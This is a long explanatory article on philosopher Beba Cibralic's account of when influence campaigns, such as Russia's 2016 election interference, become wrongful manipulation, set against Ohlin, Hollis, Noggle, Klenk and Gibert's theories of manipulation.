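# Beba Cibralic on when AI persuasion becomes wrongful manipulation

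## Who Beba Cibralic is and how she came to the ethics of influence

Beba Cibralic is a philosopher who works on influence, deception and artificial intelligence (AI). In her main article on the ethics of influence, she asks how to tell permissible persuasion from impermissible manipulation. She uses "persuasion" to mean convincing someone with arguments or reasons, and her working definition of "manipulation" is influencing someone's beliefs, desires or behaviour without their conscious awareness. She writes mainly about information campaigns that governments and their agents run to sway public opinion, and her leading example is Russia's effort to influence the 2016 United States presidential election.

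Cibralic has also taken part, separately from her ethical work, in experiments on persuasion by large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In her ethical account, she writes about campaigns in general and does not discuss AI systems, so any conclusion about chatbots drawn from her criteria is an inference, not a position she has taken.

### Career and writings

Cibralic studied philosophy and political science at Wellesley College and took a master's degree at Peking University. In 2018 she spent a summer at the Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, and co-wrote two short pieces for its magazine on Russian disinformation and election meddling. Her CV lists a 2019 talk on the ethics of influence operations and a 2021 talk on the line between permissible and impermissible influence online. She completed her doctorate at Georgetown University in 2022. Her dissertation was on the ethical,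 political and legal status of foreign influence campaigns, according to *Beba Cibralic*, a profile by MINT, a research lab on AI and normative theory. David Luban, a professor of law and philosophy, chaired her committee, and several of the arguments below began as his suggestions.

From 2022 to 2024 she led work on responsible AI at the bank JPMorgan Chase, where she mapped ethical risks in AI projects and trained staff. She has been an associate fellow of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge since 2022, and she joined the research organisation RAND in 2024. She probably still works at RAND, since the Knight First Amendment Institute's undated profile, *Beba Cibralic*, describes her as a RAND researcher focusing on AI governance, and RAND published two works of hers in the summer of 2026. Both works concern AI, but neither is a study of persuasion.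 *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) examines what businesses and civil society can do about AI risks. *The Strategist's Dilemma* (Cibralic, 2026) is about how national leaders should weigh duties to their own citizens against duties to everyone.

Cibralic set out her account of influence in a law journal article, *Influence, War, and Ethics* (2023), where she rejected the frameworks that international lawyers had applied to influence campaigns and sketched an alternative. Her direct work on AI persuasion is part of a project called MindGames, for which her CV lists Ned Cooper, Cameron Jones, Jared Moore and Rasmus Overmark as co-authors. The project has produced two papers, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) and *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026). The table lists her writings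 related to influence and her book on machine agency.

| Work | Status | Does it concern AI? |
|---|---|---|
| *Russia's Disinformation Game in Southeast Asia* (2018, with Aaron Connelly) | Published, *Lowy Interpreter* | No |
| *Trump-Putin: Beyond Election Meddling* (2018, with Daniel Flitton) | Published, *Lowy Interpreter* | No |
| *Reframing Foreign Influence* (2022) | Doctoral dissertation | No; its subject is foreign influence campaigns |
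| *Influence, War, and Ethics* | Published, peer-reviewed; the journal dates it 2023, her CV 2024 | No |
| *A Topography of Information-Based Foreign Influence* (2024) | Published chapter, Oxford University Press | No; it concerns how influence campaigns work |
| *The Nefarious Actor Problem* | Under revision for the journal *Social Epistemology* in a CV from about the end of 2024 | Not by its title, which names disinformation, political speech and online manipulation |
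| *Machine Agency* (2025, with James Mattingly) | Published book, MIT Press | Yes; a textbook on the philosophy of machine agency |
| *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* | Preprint, July 2025 | Yes |
| *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* | Preprint, February 2026 | Yes |

### Persuasion and the influences she contrasts with it

An employee who argues for a raise by pointing to a year of good results is persuading the employer. Cibralic thinks many people would find this kind of influence morally acceptable, and she contrasts it with several kinds that people generally condemn.

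Coercion means threatening to make a person much worse off if they refuse, compared with either their present position or the one they ought to have. A parent coerces a child by threatening a harsh punishment unless she is kinder to her sister, and Cibralic holds that the good aim does not remove the wrong in the act. Undue inducement means making an offer so attractive that it clouds rational judgement, such as cash in hand for a kidney. She separately lists "no choice" situations, in which a person accepts a bad offer because there is no decent alternative, as when a robber demands "your money or your life".

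In cases of deception, someone agrees to something they would have refused if they hadn't been deceived. For example, a buyer takes a used car because the seller lied about a crash. Cibralic's own example is a person who consents to sex falsely believing that their partner is wearing a condom.

She offers these as rough definitions and borrows much of them, taking coercion from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer and undue inducement from Nir Eyal's work on informed consent. The definitions describe ways of undermining a person's consent. A propagandist, unlike a surgeon or a salesman, seldom asks for consent, so the definitions apply to political influence only by analogy. The definition of deception carries over best, because a false belief can lead someone to vote or share a post just as it can lead them to sign an agreement.

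### The 2016 campaign and the language of war

Cibralic's account grew out of an argument among international lawyers. Before the 2016 election, Russian agents hacked the servers of the Democratic National Committee and released what they found through outlets such as WikiLeaks. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran social media accounts that appeared to belong to Americans. Many people thought Russia had wronged the United States, but lawyers struggled to identify the rule it had broken.

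Some commentators used the term "information warfare". Cibralic accepts it only within armed conflict, where information has long been a means of fighting. Lawyers generally assume that an armed attack involves physical destruction. Calling an influence campaign an armed attack would license military force against an adversary that had destroyed nothing. Even as a metaphor, the term encourages a warlike response without the work of justifying one, and institutions find such a category hard to give up once they have organised themselves around it. The term also suggests a single coordinated enemy. Russian state broadcasters, internet trolls and conspiracy theorists do sometimes act together, but Cibralic wants proof of that in each case. Most of these objections are predictions about what the term will lead people to do, and she cites no government that has answered an influence campaign with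 force. They are good reasons to be cautious about the term, but they don't explain what was wrong with the campaign.

The law of sovereignty was little help. A state breaks the rule against intervention when it coerces another state on matters that state is free to decide, such as its choice of political system. Most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, concluded that election interference through social media is not coercion. According to the Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, states have reached no consensus that foreign interference is illegal if it neither alters the vote count nor prevents an orderly election.

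### Ohlin's argument from self-determination

Jens David Ohlin, a law professor at Cornell, took this failure as a sign that lawyers were using the wrong concept. In his 2017 essay *Did Russian Cyber Interference in the 2016 Election Violate International Law?*, he argued that the intuition of wrongdoing was sound and that self-determination, a people's right to decide its own political arrangements and future, explained it better than sovereignty did. He developed the case in his 2020 book *Election Interference*, which is the work Cibralic answers.

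He starts his argument with what makes an election a people's own decision. Citizens have to deliberate, which requires freedom of thought, speech and the press, and open access to information. Those freedoms serve the members of the political community, because the decision is theirs. Democracies therefore limit who may take part. Foreigners may not vote in American elections or donate to campaigns, however well informed or well meaning they are.

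Ohlin accepts that Americans may read Russian arguments and be convinced by them. He condemns Russians who pretend to be Americans, because readers then mistake an outsider's voice for one of their own. Tenants would have a similar complaint if their landlord's agent attended tenants' association meetings posing as a tenant. The agent might say nothing false about the building, and the tenants would gladly have heard the landlord's case from the landlord, but they believed they were learning what their fellow tenants thought. On this view, fact-checking cannot remove the wrong. Ohlin treats American trolls differently for the same reason, since Americans who corrupt their own debate do not put an outsider's will in place of the people's.

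Clarke (2021), in *Is cyber-election interference a violation of the right to self-determination?*, welcomed the book as a valuable correction to the debate. Other lawyers have doubts about the doctrine. Claims of self-determination usually come from groups that want a state or live under colonial rule, and neither was true of Americans in 2016. Cibralic notes this difficulty but sets it aside, because she wants to know whether Ohlin has described the wrong correctly, regardless of current law.

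### Her objections, and how well they hold

Cibralic argues that a foreign campaign cannot succeed unless a willing domestic audience takes up its material and amplifies it. If a story starts abroad and spreads widely in the United States, at least some of the Americans who passed it on presumably found it relevant to political debate. They used their own judgement about what to discuss, which is part of self-determination. The story may be false, which harms democratic decisions, but Ohlin does not base his argument on falsehood.

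Ohlin can reply that the audience was duped. Cibralic anticipates this and grants that Americans might not have spread the material had they known who was speaking, but she says only that the point is "not strong enough to show that self-determination has been undermined". Her argument needs more than that, because her own definition of deception supports Ohlin's reply. A deceived person's consent fails when the person would have refused knowing the truth. An American who shared a post only because a fellow citizen seemed to have written it acted willingly in the same sense as the buyer of the crashed car. Cibralic also holds that hearers use a speaker's identity to judge how far to trust what they hear, so the false identity damaged the judgement her objection relies on.

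So willing uptake is not a reply to Ohlin where it depended on the lie, though it may be one in other cases. A committed partisan might have shared a flattering post whoever wrote it, in which case the false name made no difference. Other people saw the post only after a real friend had shared it and sincerely approved of it. The strength of the objection depends on how many people were in each group, and Cibralic gives no figures.

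Ohlin's argument also has a gap. Citizens and candidates mislead voters in every election, and the result still counts as the people's choice, so deceiving an audience does not by itself prevent a people from determining itself. The international lawyer Nicholas Tsagourias tries to address this. According to CNAS (2020), a Washington think tank, he holds that disinformation and hack-and-leak operations replace the authentic process of self-determination with an artificially constructed one. *Electoral cyber interference, self-determination and the principle of non-intervention in cyberspace* makes a related proposal, that control over choices is the core of unlawful intervention. If either view is right, an audience's willingness settles little, because people can be willing even when someone else has arranged their choices. But domestic propagandists can arrange choices too, so Ohlin has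 to return to the boundary between members and outsiders to explain why only foreigners violate self-determination.

Cibralic thinks that this boundary cannot hold for speech online. Tracing where a piece of information came from is difficult but possible, while tracing an idea is much harder. A commentator on Fox News may form an opinion partly from articles in Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, or from a thread on Reddit. An idea may also begin in the United States, be amplified by foreign accounts that see its power, and then spread further back in the United States. She asks at what point such an opinion becomes foreign. That is a good question for anybody measuring how much of a debate came from abroad, and she points to research that traces much of the trouble to domestic sources, including traditional media. It is a weaker objection to Ohlin, whose complaint is about who is speaking.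 Whether a Russian employee or an American ran an account under an American name does not depend on where the opinions posted there came from. Cibralic accepts that there is good evidence of coordinated Russian activity.

Her remaining objection is that Ohlin misidentifies the source of the wrong. An American on the right might pose online as a liberal Democrat. This deceives readers about who is speaking, which seems objectionable in at least some cases, but Ohlin's principle gives them no grounds for complaint because no foreigner is involved. Cibralic infers that the deception makes Ohlin's argument compelling, and that a transparency regime designed to single out foreigners has the wrong target.

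Ohlin could consistently accept the example and answer that a foreign impostor commits two wrongs, deceiving readers and taking part in a decision reserved for members, while the American troll commits only the first. Cibralic partly agrees. She calls the laws on foreign agents and foreign campaign spending important, and she accepts that it matters when a state amplifies material abroad to serve its own interests. Her objection supports a narrower conclusion, that people can condemn false identities without appealing to self-determination. Ohlin's best answer on willing uptake, that the audience was duped, is a complaint of this kind, and it applies equally to an American impostor.

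## Cibralic's account of when influence is impermissible

### Lady Russell's advice

After rejecting the lawyers' frameworks, Cibralic begins her own account with a case from private life. In Jane Austen's novel *Persuasion*, Lady Russell, the best friend of Anne Elliot's late mother, talks Anne out of marrying the man she loves. Lady Russell has Anne's interests at heart, and Anne trusts her. Anne meets the man again seven years later, when she is older and relies less on advisers. Cibralic uses the case to ask whether Lady Russell's influence was permissible.

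Many people would say Lady Russell's influence on Anne was acceptable because she gave Anne reasons, as friends and parents do every day. Others would judge it by her goal. Lady Macbeth persuades her husband to murder a king, while Harry Potter persuades a teacher to share a painful memory that will help defeat Voldemort. If the goal decides the matter, Lady Russell did badly however kind her motives, because she steered Anne away from marrying for love. Others would consider the relationship between the two women. Austen hints that Anne's regard for Lady Russell moved her as much as the arguments did. It might also matter whether Anne was able to understand the influence, and whether Lady Russell stood to gain.

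Cibralic doesn't choose between these answers. The case shows that classifying an act as persuasion doesn't settle whether it is permissible. Lady Russell passes both of the tests Cibralic later proposes, since she is open about who she is and apparently says nothing false. Someone who thinks she took advantage of a young woman's deference would have to object on other grounds.

### Manipulation as hidden influence

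Cibralic relies on Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019), which describes manipulation as exploiting weaknesses in a person's thinking or feelings to steer their decisions toward the manipulator's ends.

They give the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late. She can argue that summer shoppers come in the evening, offer overtime pay, or threaten to fire anyone who refuses. In each case her staff understand what she is doing, and even under threat the decision to comply is their own. If she has no power to fire anyone, the threat becomes manipulation, because she has misled them about their options.

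For Susser and colleagues, influence is strictly manipulative only if the manipulator intentionally conceals it, and this is the only condition they require. They give two examples about drinking. In the first, friends parade martinis in front of a person who ought not to drink. They aren't manipulating the person, because they are tempting them openly. In the second, friends secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing that the person worries about gaining weight, and the person stays sober. These friends are manipulators, even though the person would agree that staying sober was the better choice. People can weigh an influence, and resist it or give in to it, only if they know about it. On their account, manipulators usually exploit weaknesses, and tailoring the influence to one individual makes the manipulation worse.

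On Cibralic's account, impermissible influence harms autonomy, meaning a person's ability to steer their own life toward ends they would endorse on reflection. It does so even if the outcome is good or would have been the same anyway. People want to choose their own furniture even though a decorator might choose better, and they would feel estranged from their choice if they learned that someone had secretly arranged it.

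Cibralic values this definition because it identifies the harm and draws attention to whose ends the influence serves. But she applies it loosely. She says it is hard to tell whether Lady Macbeth persuaded her husband or manipulated him, since she mixed reasons with appeals to emotion. She also finds advertisements hard to classify when they offer reasons while subtly influencing desires. Susser and colleagues reject the contrast between reason and emotion as the test and ask only whether the person was aware of the influence. Macbeth can see that his wife is trying to influence him, so on their view she doesn't manipulate him. Advertisements remain hard to classify, but only because viewers may not notice how they are being influenced.

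### Hollis's five factors

To move from individuals to campaigns, Cibralic adopts a framework from the law professor Duncan Hollis. In *The Influence of War; The War for Influence* (2018), Hollis considered whether international law could constrain influence operations, which are roughly what Cibralic calls information-based influence campaigns. He doubted that it could, except in a few cases such as campaigns that encourage genocide, because the operations work on people's minds. But he also proposed five factors for distinguishing one operation from another, and Cibralic uses them for ethics. She considers it a strength that none of them depends on whether the speaker is foreign.

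| Factor | The question Hollis raises | Its place in Cibralic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Does the state admit authorship ("white"), leave the source unclear ("gray") or pin the message on someone else ("black")? | A central criterion, as speaker-identity deception |
| Deception | Is the content true? | A central criterion, as information quality |
| Purpose | Does the operation aim to shift general attitudes, or to produce a particular act such as a vote? | Not a criterion, though it affects her judgement of cases |
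| Scale | How much can the operation achieve for its cost? | Not wrong in itself |
| Effects | How certain is a measurable loss of human agency? | Not a separate criterion, but close to her test of decision-making capacity |

Hollis separates influence operations that are a normal part of human interaction from those that are legally and morally controversial. Cibralic replies that plenty of normal influence is controversial, so the fact that a kind of influence is common doesn't make it permissible. States have always spied, and political advertisers routinely target voters' biases, yet people object to both.

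She also thinks Hollis should have separated factors that are dubious in themselves from factors that are not. A lie told to one person for a good purpose is still questionable, because it often tries to make that person trust something untrustworthy. Public health campaigns reach millions of people, and that alone doesn't make them questionable. Scale can still matter a good deal when something else is wrong, because a lie told to millions can do more damage than a lie told to one person.

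### Lying about who is speaking

Cibralic keeps two of the five factors, speaker-identity deception and information quality, as her central criteria. The first is misleading an audience about who is speaking. The second is whether what the speaker says is true, accurate and not misleading. She picks these two because she thinks they matter most morally and are easier to apply than a speaker's intentions, which she calls slippery.

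One of her examples comes from China, where the government organises paid commentators to post on social media as if they were ordinary citizens. Their task is to change the subject or bury criticism under positive messages. Such a post may deceive readers about who wrote it and why, even if it says nothing false about the world.

Lying about identity is suspect for the same reasons as lying in general, and Cibralic takes several of these from the philosopher Claudia Mills. People who act on a false belief are more likely to come to harm, and holding a false belief is arguably bad for them even if no harm follows. Lies also often breach trust, and they reveal a flaw of character. Cibralic adds that a lie about identity can hide bad character too. She takes another reason from Hannah Arendt, who wrote that human fragility makes deception easy. A liar therefore exploits a natural human weakness.

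A false identity also makes it harder to judge the message, because people can't check the evidence for most political claims themselves and have to rely on what they know about the speaker. Readers who know that a post on gun control comes from a lobbyist for the National Rifle Association can dismiss it, check another source or ask whether someone is trying to manipulate them. They have less reason to do any of this if they think the lobbyist is a neighbour.

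Anonymity is different, because readers of an anonymous post know that the author's identity is missing and can allow for that. Whether silence about identity deceives anyone depends on the setting. Reddit users expect to talk to strangers under invented names, whereas people on Facebook generally expect to know who is speaking. Cibralic adds that speakers can deceive by not saying who they are when they know the audience will attribute the message to a particular other person.

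### Two cases of true information from a false source

Cibralic then looks for exceptions. In her first case, government employees join violent extremist communities online under false identities and try to make the members question their beliefs. They share only accurate information that doesn't mislead. The members would refuse to talk to the employees if they knew they worked for the government. She bases the case on real practice, citing reports that the British government has run social media accounts under aliases alongside its openly marked ones.

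Her second case came from David Luban. In it, the United States government knows that China is doing things in Latin America that the public there should hear about. But the United States has a well-deserved reputation in the region for violence and interference, so people may ignore anything it says. Its employees therefore hide their identities and pass true reports to local media.

Cibralic says the deception is arguably justified in both cases because the speakers are trying to spread the truth for an arguably good end that they couldn't otherwise reach. She gives whistleblowers who act in the public interest as another example. Her reasoning depends on what the speakers are trying to achieve, although she has just set intentions aside. She might reply that an outsider can judge a campaign's goal without knowing the private motives of the people who run it. In practice, though, anyone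 assessing a covert campaign has to infer both from the same limited evidence.

The Latin American case is weaker than she allows. By her own argument, a speaker's identity helps people judge reliability, and she grants that these readers have good grounds for distrusting the United States. Hiding the source removes the fact that should make them cautious. The truth of the reports doesn't justify this, because the readers can't tell a true report from a false one. Cibralic notes that the information here passes through the media, while the undercover officials speak to extremists directly, but she doesn't think this difference matters for her purposes. It probably does, since journalists might check the reports before printing them, which would give readers some of the protection they lost when the source lied.

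### Is every false identity manipulative?

The two cases raise the question of whether the officials are manipulating people, and Cibralic considers three options.

The broadest view is that lying about one's identity always manipulates the hearer to some degree. Cibralic rejects this as too broad a use of the word, because it would count as manipulators all sources who give journalists true information while concealing who they are, and everyone who tells the truth online under another identity.

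On a narrower view, a speaker manipulates only when the lie disrupts or undermines the hearer's decision-making capacity, the ability to weigh matters and choose for oneself. Cibralic calls this view more promising. She accepts that the boundary will be hard to draw in practice, but thinks it is enough if people could draw it in theory.

On the remaining option, which she calls "perhaps the most promising", nearly all identity deception manipulates, but manipulation is sometimes permissible. For example, whether an official may manipulate a violent extremist into giving up violence depends on the purpose and on how severe and invasive the methods are. Strong emotional appeals may be acceptable, but brainwashing is not.

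This last option has difficulties that Cibralic doesn't address. She rejected the broadest view because it stretched the word "manipulation" too far, but the view she seems to prefer stretches it almost as far. A journalist's truthful source still counts as manipulating readers, though perhaps not wrongly. If her objection is that ordinary truth-tellers would count as manipulators, allowing that some manipulation is permissible doesn't answer it. If her objection is that calling them manipulators seems to condemn them, the broadest view could also be saved by adding that manipulation isn't always wrong.

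She also leaves unclear whether permitting manipulation means that nothing is wrong with manipulating the extremist, or that manipulation is a pro tanto wrong, which always counts against an act but can be outweighed. Susser and colleagues take roughly the second view. They accept that someone might justifiably manipulate a kidnapper to save the victim, but say that the manipulation still does a real harm, which has to be weighed against the benefit. If manipulation always counts against an act, officials need to look for an honest method first, such as speaking to extremists from an openly marked account.

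### The test of decision-making capacity

In her summary, Cibralic uses the test from the narrower option rather than the view she called perhaps the most promising. She says people should worry about speaker-identity deception when it undermines someone's decision-making capacity, and that other instances, especially online, are "less or not concerning at all".

The two can be reconciled if nearly all identity deception manipulates and the capacity test picks out the manipulation that people should worry about. Cibralic may have meant this, but the reading has problems. The purpose of the manipulation, which was supposed to help decide whether it was permissible, is missing from the summary. The reading also conflicts with the definition she borrowed from Susser and colleagues, who hold that manipulation is the covert subversion of a person's decision-making power. They could hardly accept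 a large class of manipulation that leaves this power untouched. Cibralic would have to rely on the looser definition, influence without awareness, or say that capacity can be undermined by degrees and that only serious cases matter.

Cibralic gives no rule for deciding when influence undermines capacity, and the verdicts depend on what that means. If it means that the hearers would have acted differently had they known the truth, the undercover officials fail the test, because the extremists would have refused to talk to them, and the American officials may fail it too. If it means damage to a person's general ability to reason, almost every use of a false name on social media would pass, including the Russian employees' use of American names in 2016, which prompted the debate.

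Her argument would work better with a meaning between these, on which the lie deprives hearers of something they need to judge the matter. An extremist can follow a sound argument against violence without knowing who is making it, but an editor who receives a report about China has much more need to know that the American government wrote it. This reading would explain why identity matters more in some exchanges than in others, but Cibralic doesn't propose it, and it would count against one of her own examples.

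She says instead that some kind of authority must draw these distinctions in context, but she doesn't say which. Both of her test cases involve government employees, so an authority within the same government would be judging lies told on that government's behalf, and it would have a strong reason to find that the hearers' capacity was intact. An independent court or regulator would be more credible, but it would still need a basis for its judgments. Susser and colleagues admit that it is hard to establish whether a particular person was manipulated, since that requires knowing both what the influencer intended and what the target believed. They suggest examining the practice instead, by asking whether the influencer tried to conceal it, meant to exploit people's weaknesses and aimed it at particular individuals. An authority could investigate those questions without knowing anyone's private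 thoughts.

### The quality of the information

Cibralic takes a firmer position on misinformation and disinformation, which she thinks are a problem whoever spreads them and for whatever reason. They weaken people's belief in well-supported facts, leave citizens without a common set of facts to argue from, and feed polarisation, distrust of institutions and dangerous conspiracy theories. If the information is true and not misleading, she is less concerned about where it came from.

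Cibralic recognizes that people can use the truth for bad ends. Russian agents leaked genuine emails in 2016. The United States also released accurate information for political purposes in early 2022, when Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. Luban raised a harder case with her, in which a hostile power uses true information to push a democracy past the point where disagreement turns into violence. Cibralic replies that the effects of a piece of information are difficult to predict, and that people may accept some risk in return for a society in which the truth is told. This is a good reason not to suppress true information, but a poor defence of somebody who releases it hoping for violence. Her reply addresses what the public should tolerate, but not whether the speaker acts wrongly, which Luban's case also raises. She can't easily condemn the speaker without appealing to the speaker's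 intentions, which she had set aside.

Cibralic's standard depends heavily on what counts as "not misleading". Susser and colleagues point out that a manipulator can use only true statements, for example by reminding people of unimportant facts so that they give them too much weight. They mention a campaign in Minnesota that told residents that 90% of them paid their taxes, in order to prompt the rest to pay. The figure was true, but they think the campaign may have been manipulative, depending on how the state presented it, because its purpose may have been hidden. A speaker can also practise selective disclosure, telling people only the truths that favour the choice the speaker wants. Cibralic's standard rules out a great deal of ordinary campaigning if selective disclosure counts as misleading, and allows some of the most effective ways of steering people if it doesn't.

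Opinions also pose a difficulty, because information quality applies only to claims that can be true or false, and much political speech consists of praise, blame and calls to action. A Russian employee who posts "I'm voting for him" as an invented American has lied about who is speaking, but a reader can't fact-check the sentiment. Whether messages like this are permissible depends entirely on the criterion for identity deception, whose boundary is less certain than the one for information quality.

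Cibralic says at the outset that her considerations are suggestive. They help people see how strong a campaign's justification is, but can't by themselves determine whether the campaign is permissible. She contrasts this approach with Ohlin's blanket objection to foreigners who pose as citizens, and with traditional just war theory, which lists conditions, such as a just cause and last resort, that together make a war permissible. She would eventually like a theory of influence with a similar structure, and describes her article as a start. This is a fair answer to the complaint that she offers no checklist, but it doesn't excuse the mismatch between the option she seems to prefer and the test she ends with. Even someone judging case by case needs to know whether to ask about purpose, capacity or both.

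Cibralic may say more about this in her paper "The Nefarious Actor Problem", but no published version appears to exist, and it isn't clear from the title how she would draw the line. A conference accepted a talk with almost the same title for November 2021, but she didn't give it because of the pandemic.

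## Other accounts of what makes manipulation wrong, and where they part from hers

Cibralic's test of decision-making capacity rests on the common assumption that troubling influence damages the way a person decides. Philosophers who share this assumption disagree about what the damage is, and some deny that it is what makes manipulation wrong. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), Robert Noggle separates the question of which kinds of influence are manipulative from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. Cibralic takes her answer to the first mostly from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who treat manipulation as hidden influence. Her two criteria, speaker-identity deception and information quality, help answer the second.

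### Getting around reason

A common view is that manipulation gets around a person's reason instead of appealing to it. If subliminal advertising worked as people often imagine, an unnoticed message reading "Drink Coke" would send a viewer to the shop without any thought. Real subliminal messages almost certainly have nothing like this power, but the example shows why the view is attractive. The viewer would have no chance to accept or reject the suggestion, whereas even a poor argument for buying the drink would give them one.

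Hardly any everyday manipulation works like this. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it a good deal. If defenders extend the view to every influence that isn't rational, it covers too much, including graphic pictures of the effects of smoking and a smart suit worn to an interview.

Massimo Renzo avoids both problems by dropping the idea of bypassing. He thinks manipulators exploit a person's ability to respond to reasons, so that the person fails to do what they have reason to do, or does it for the wrong reason. Noggle worries about views of this type because "reason" has several meanings. What someone has moral reason to do may differ from what serves their interests, or from what they believe they should do, and the verdict may depend on which meaning is used.

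Cibralic's view is close to this family of views, since people can't deliberate about an influence they don't notice. Renzo's version resembles the most useful reading of her capacity test, that a lie deprives hearers of something they need to judge the matter. Neither Renzo's version nor this reading of her test requires lasting damage to a person's ability to think.

### Inducing mistakes

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compared a manipulator to someone operating three levers inside another person: belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. People should attend to beliefs that are true and relevant, their desires should match what they think they have most reason to do, and their emotions should suit the situation. Noggle holds that a person acts manipulatively by trying to move someone further from these ideals.

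Shakespeare's Iago wants Othello to believe that his wife, Desdemona, is unfaithful. He drops hints, draws attention to a misplaced handkerchief, and stirs up a jealousy that would be appropriate only if the accusation were true. Some of what he points out is accurate but irrelevant. Noggle's account covers the insinuations, the red herrings and the incitement, because with all three Iago is trying to make Othello go wrong.

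Nagging and peer pressure are harder to explain, because they needn't involve tricking anyone. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, Noggle later argued that such pressure works only when the target acts akratically, or against their own better judgement. Giving in is then also a mistake, and manipulation is the attempt to get someone to make a mistake. This seems true of a teenager who smokes to please friends while knowing it is foolish. The account fits less well when a tired parent decides that an hour of quiet is worth the price of a phone, since the parent may be right.

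Noggle's ideals also apply to opinions, which fall outside Cibralic's standard of information quality. On his view, a furious post published under an invented American identity is manipulative if its author is trying to provoke anger that the author considers unwarranted. This fills a gap in Cibralic's account, but applying it requires knowing what the author thought, and she prefers her criteria partly because they don't require this.

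### Not caring about reasons

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, thinks these accounts require too much scheming. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk (2021) defines manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether the method reveals to that person whatever reasons there are for doing, thinking or feeling it.

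Klenk borrows an example from Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike considers dangerous. All weekend he tells her that she will make her parents sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike may have good reasons for wanting her to stay, and he sincerely thinks she ought to feel guilty. On Klenk's account, Mike manipulates her because he chose guilt for its effect and would have used it even if it showed her no reason to stay.

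Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, compares manipulators to bullshitters in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, people who don't care whether what they say is true, unlike liars, who want to communicate something false. The strength of this account is that it covers cases like an advertiser who tests fifty slogans and keeps the one that sells best. The advertiser may have no wish to deceive anybody or impair anyone's reasoning, but never asked whether the slogan gave people a reason to buy.

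The definition also covers parents who distract or coax small children. Klenk accepts this, because he doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition and suspects that it is often permissible. Cibralic, however, needs to determine which manipulators act wrongly, and his definition alone wouldn't let her do that.

### Rights instead of reasoning

In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023), Sophie Gibert rejects the view that manipulation is wrong because of its effect on the target's reasoning. Most philosophers, she says, think they can explain in non-moral terms why manipulation is wrong, without reference to any other wrong. The usual explanation, which she calls the Reasoning View, is that manipulation impairs or circumvents the target's practical reasoning, or influences it non-rationally.

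In one of Gibert's examples, a saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the sweaters and ties. After seeing what the suits cost, he is willing to pay more for a tie than he would have been otherwise. The saleswoman has made his reasoning worse, but Gibert doesn't think she has wronged him at all. If Gibert is right, worse reasoning isn't enough to make manipulation wrong. She proposes that manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right against interference.

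Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, replies that many of Gibert's examples come from negotiation, courtrooms and games, where people dispute whether such tactics are acceptable. People also constantly complain of being manipulated, and Gibert has to explain why so many of them misidentify what is wrong. She also has no general theory of the rights she relies on. In another of Gibert's examples, Molly wants to date Tom, so she truthfully tells him that her friend Sue has only ever dated tall men. She hopes that Tom, who isn't tall, will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer finds it arbitrary to recognise that right while denying a right against manipulation.

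Cibralic would probably condemn Molly too, since her standard requires information not to mislead. But she explains the harm of impermissible influence by its effect on autonomy, and Gibert denies that preventing people from acting autonomously is what makes manipulation wrong. Cibralic doesn't answer this challenge in her article. She could keep her criteria by basing them on a right not to be misled, which would support rules against both false identities and false information. She would then need to explain that right, and the capacity test would lose much of its purpose.

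### Must manipulation be hidden?

Janice knows exactly what her father is doing. The sulking in Noggle's example is just as open. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and on Gretel's turn Hansel sulks until she gives his wishes more weight than they deserve. If these are cases of manipulation, Susser and colleagues are wrong to say that manipulation must be hidden.

Klenk has a second argument against the hidden-influence view. Suppose a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it. On this view, the salesman has not manipulated the buyer, although he behaved just as he would have with a more gullible customer. Klenk worries that this makes manipulation depend on the victim's alertness. Victims might then seem at fault for not noticing, and governments might educate the public instead of restraining manipulators. This argument is weaker than the examples.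 A defender can call the salesman's behaviour an attempt and blame him for it, as people blame a thief who finds the safe empty.

Klenk acknowledges that requiring concealment has the advantage of neatly separating manipulation from coercion, because a threat works only if the victim knows about it. Anyone who drops the requirement needs another way to distinguish the two, and Klenk intends his condition of carelessness to provide one.

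Cibralic sides with Susser and colleagues in her working definition, though her doubts about Lady Macbeth show that she doesn't do so consistently. Her two criteria are about dishonesty, so neither rules out open pressure from an honest speaker.

One of Klenk's cases tests this on a Second World War campaign of the kind Cibralic writes about. Japanese propagandists promised good treatment to African American soldiers who defected. They knew these soldiers wouldn't believe the promise, but hoped white soldiers would fear that their Black comrades might. Distrust spread, and the army withdrew the African American units. Cibralic can object to the campaign because the promise was false, even though it fooled none of the soldiers it addressed. But a sincere offer could have spread the same distrust, and neither of her criteria would count against it.

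### Must the influencer intend it?

Noggle's manipulator is always attempting something, and the manipulator Susser and colleagues describe hides the influence on purpose. Klenk requires less, and in *Interpersonal Manipulation* he describes his approach as a shift from what manipulators intend to what they fail to do. But his careless manipulator must still aim at some result, so a thing with no aims couldn't manipulate anyone on his definition.

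In his 2022 chapter, Klenk avoids this problem by focusing on the person affected. He argues that a person's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. He imagines a version of *Othello* in which Iago turns out to be a cyborg. Othello's beliefs seem to be flawed in the same way as in the original, so Iago's inner life can't be what matters. If Othello had come to suspect Desdemona because of a bad dream, his mistake would have been tragic, but no one would say he had been manipulated. Klenk concludes that technology can leave people manipulated whether or not it has intentions. He has in mind systems such as YouTube's video recommender, which may lead viewers to increasingly extreme material.

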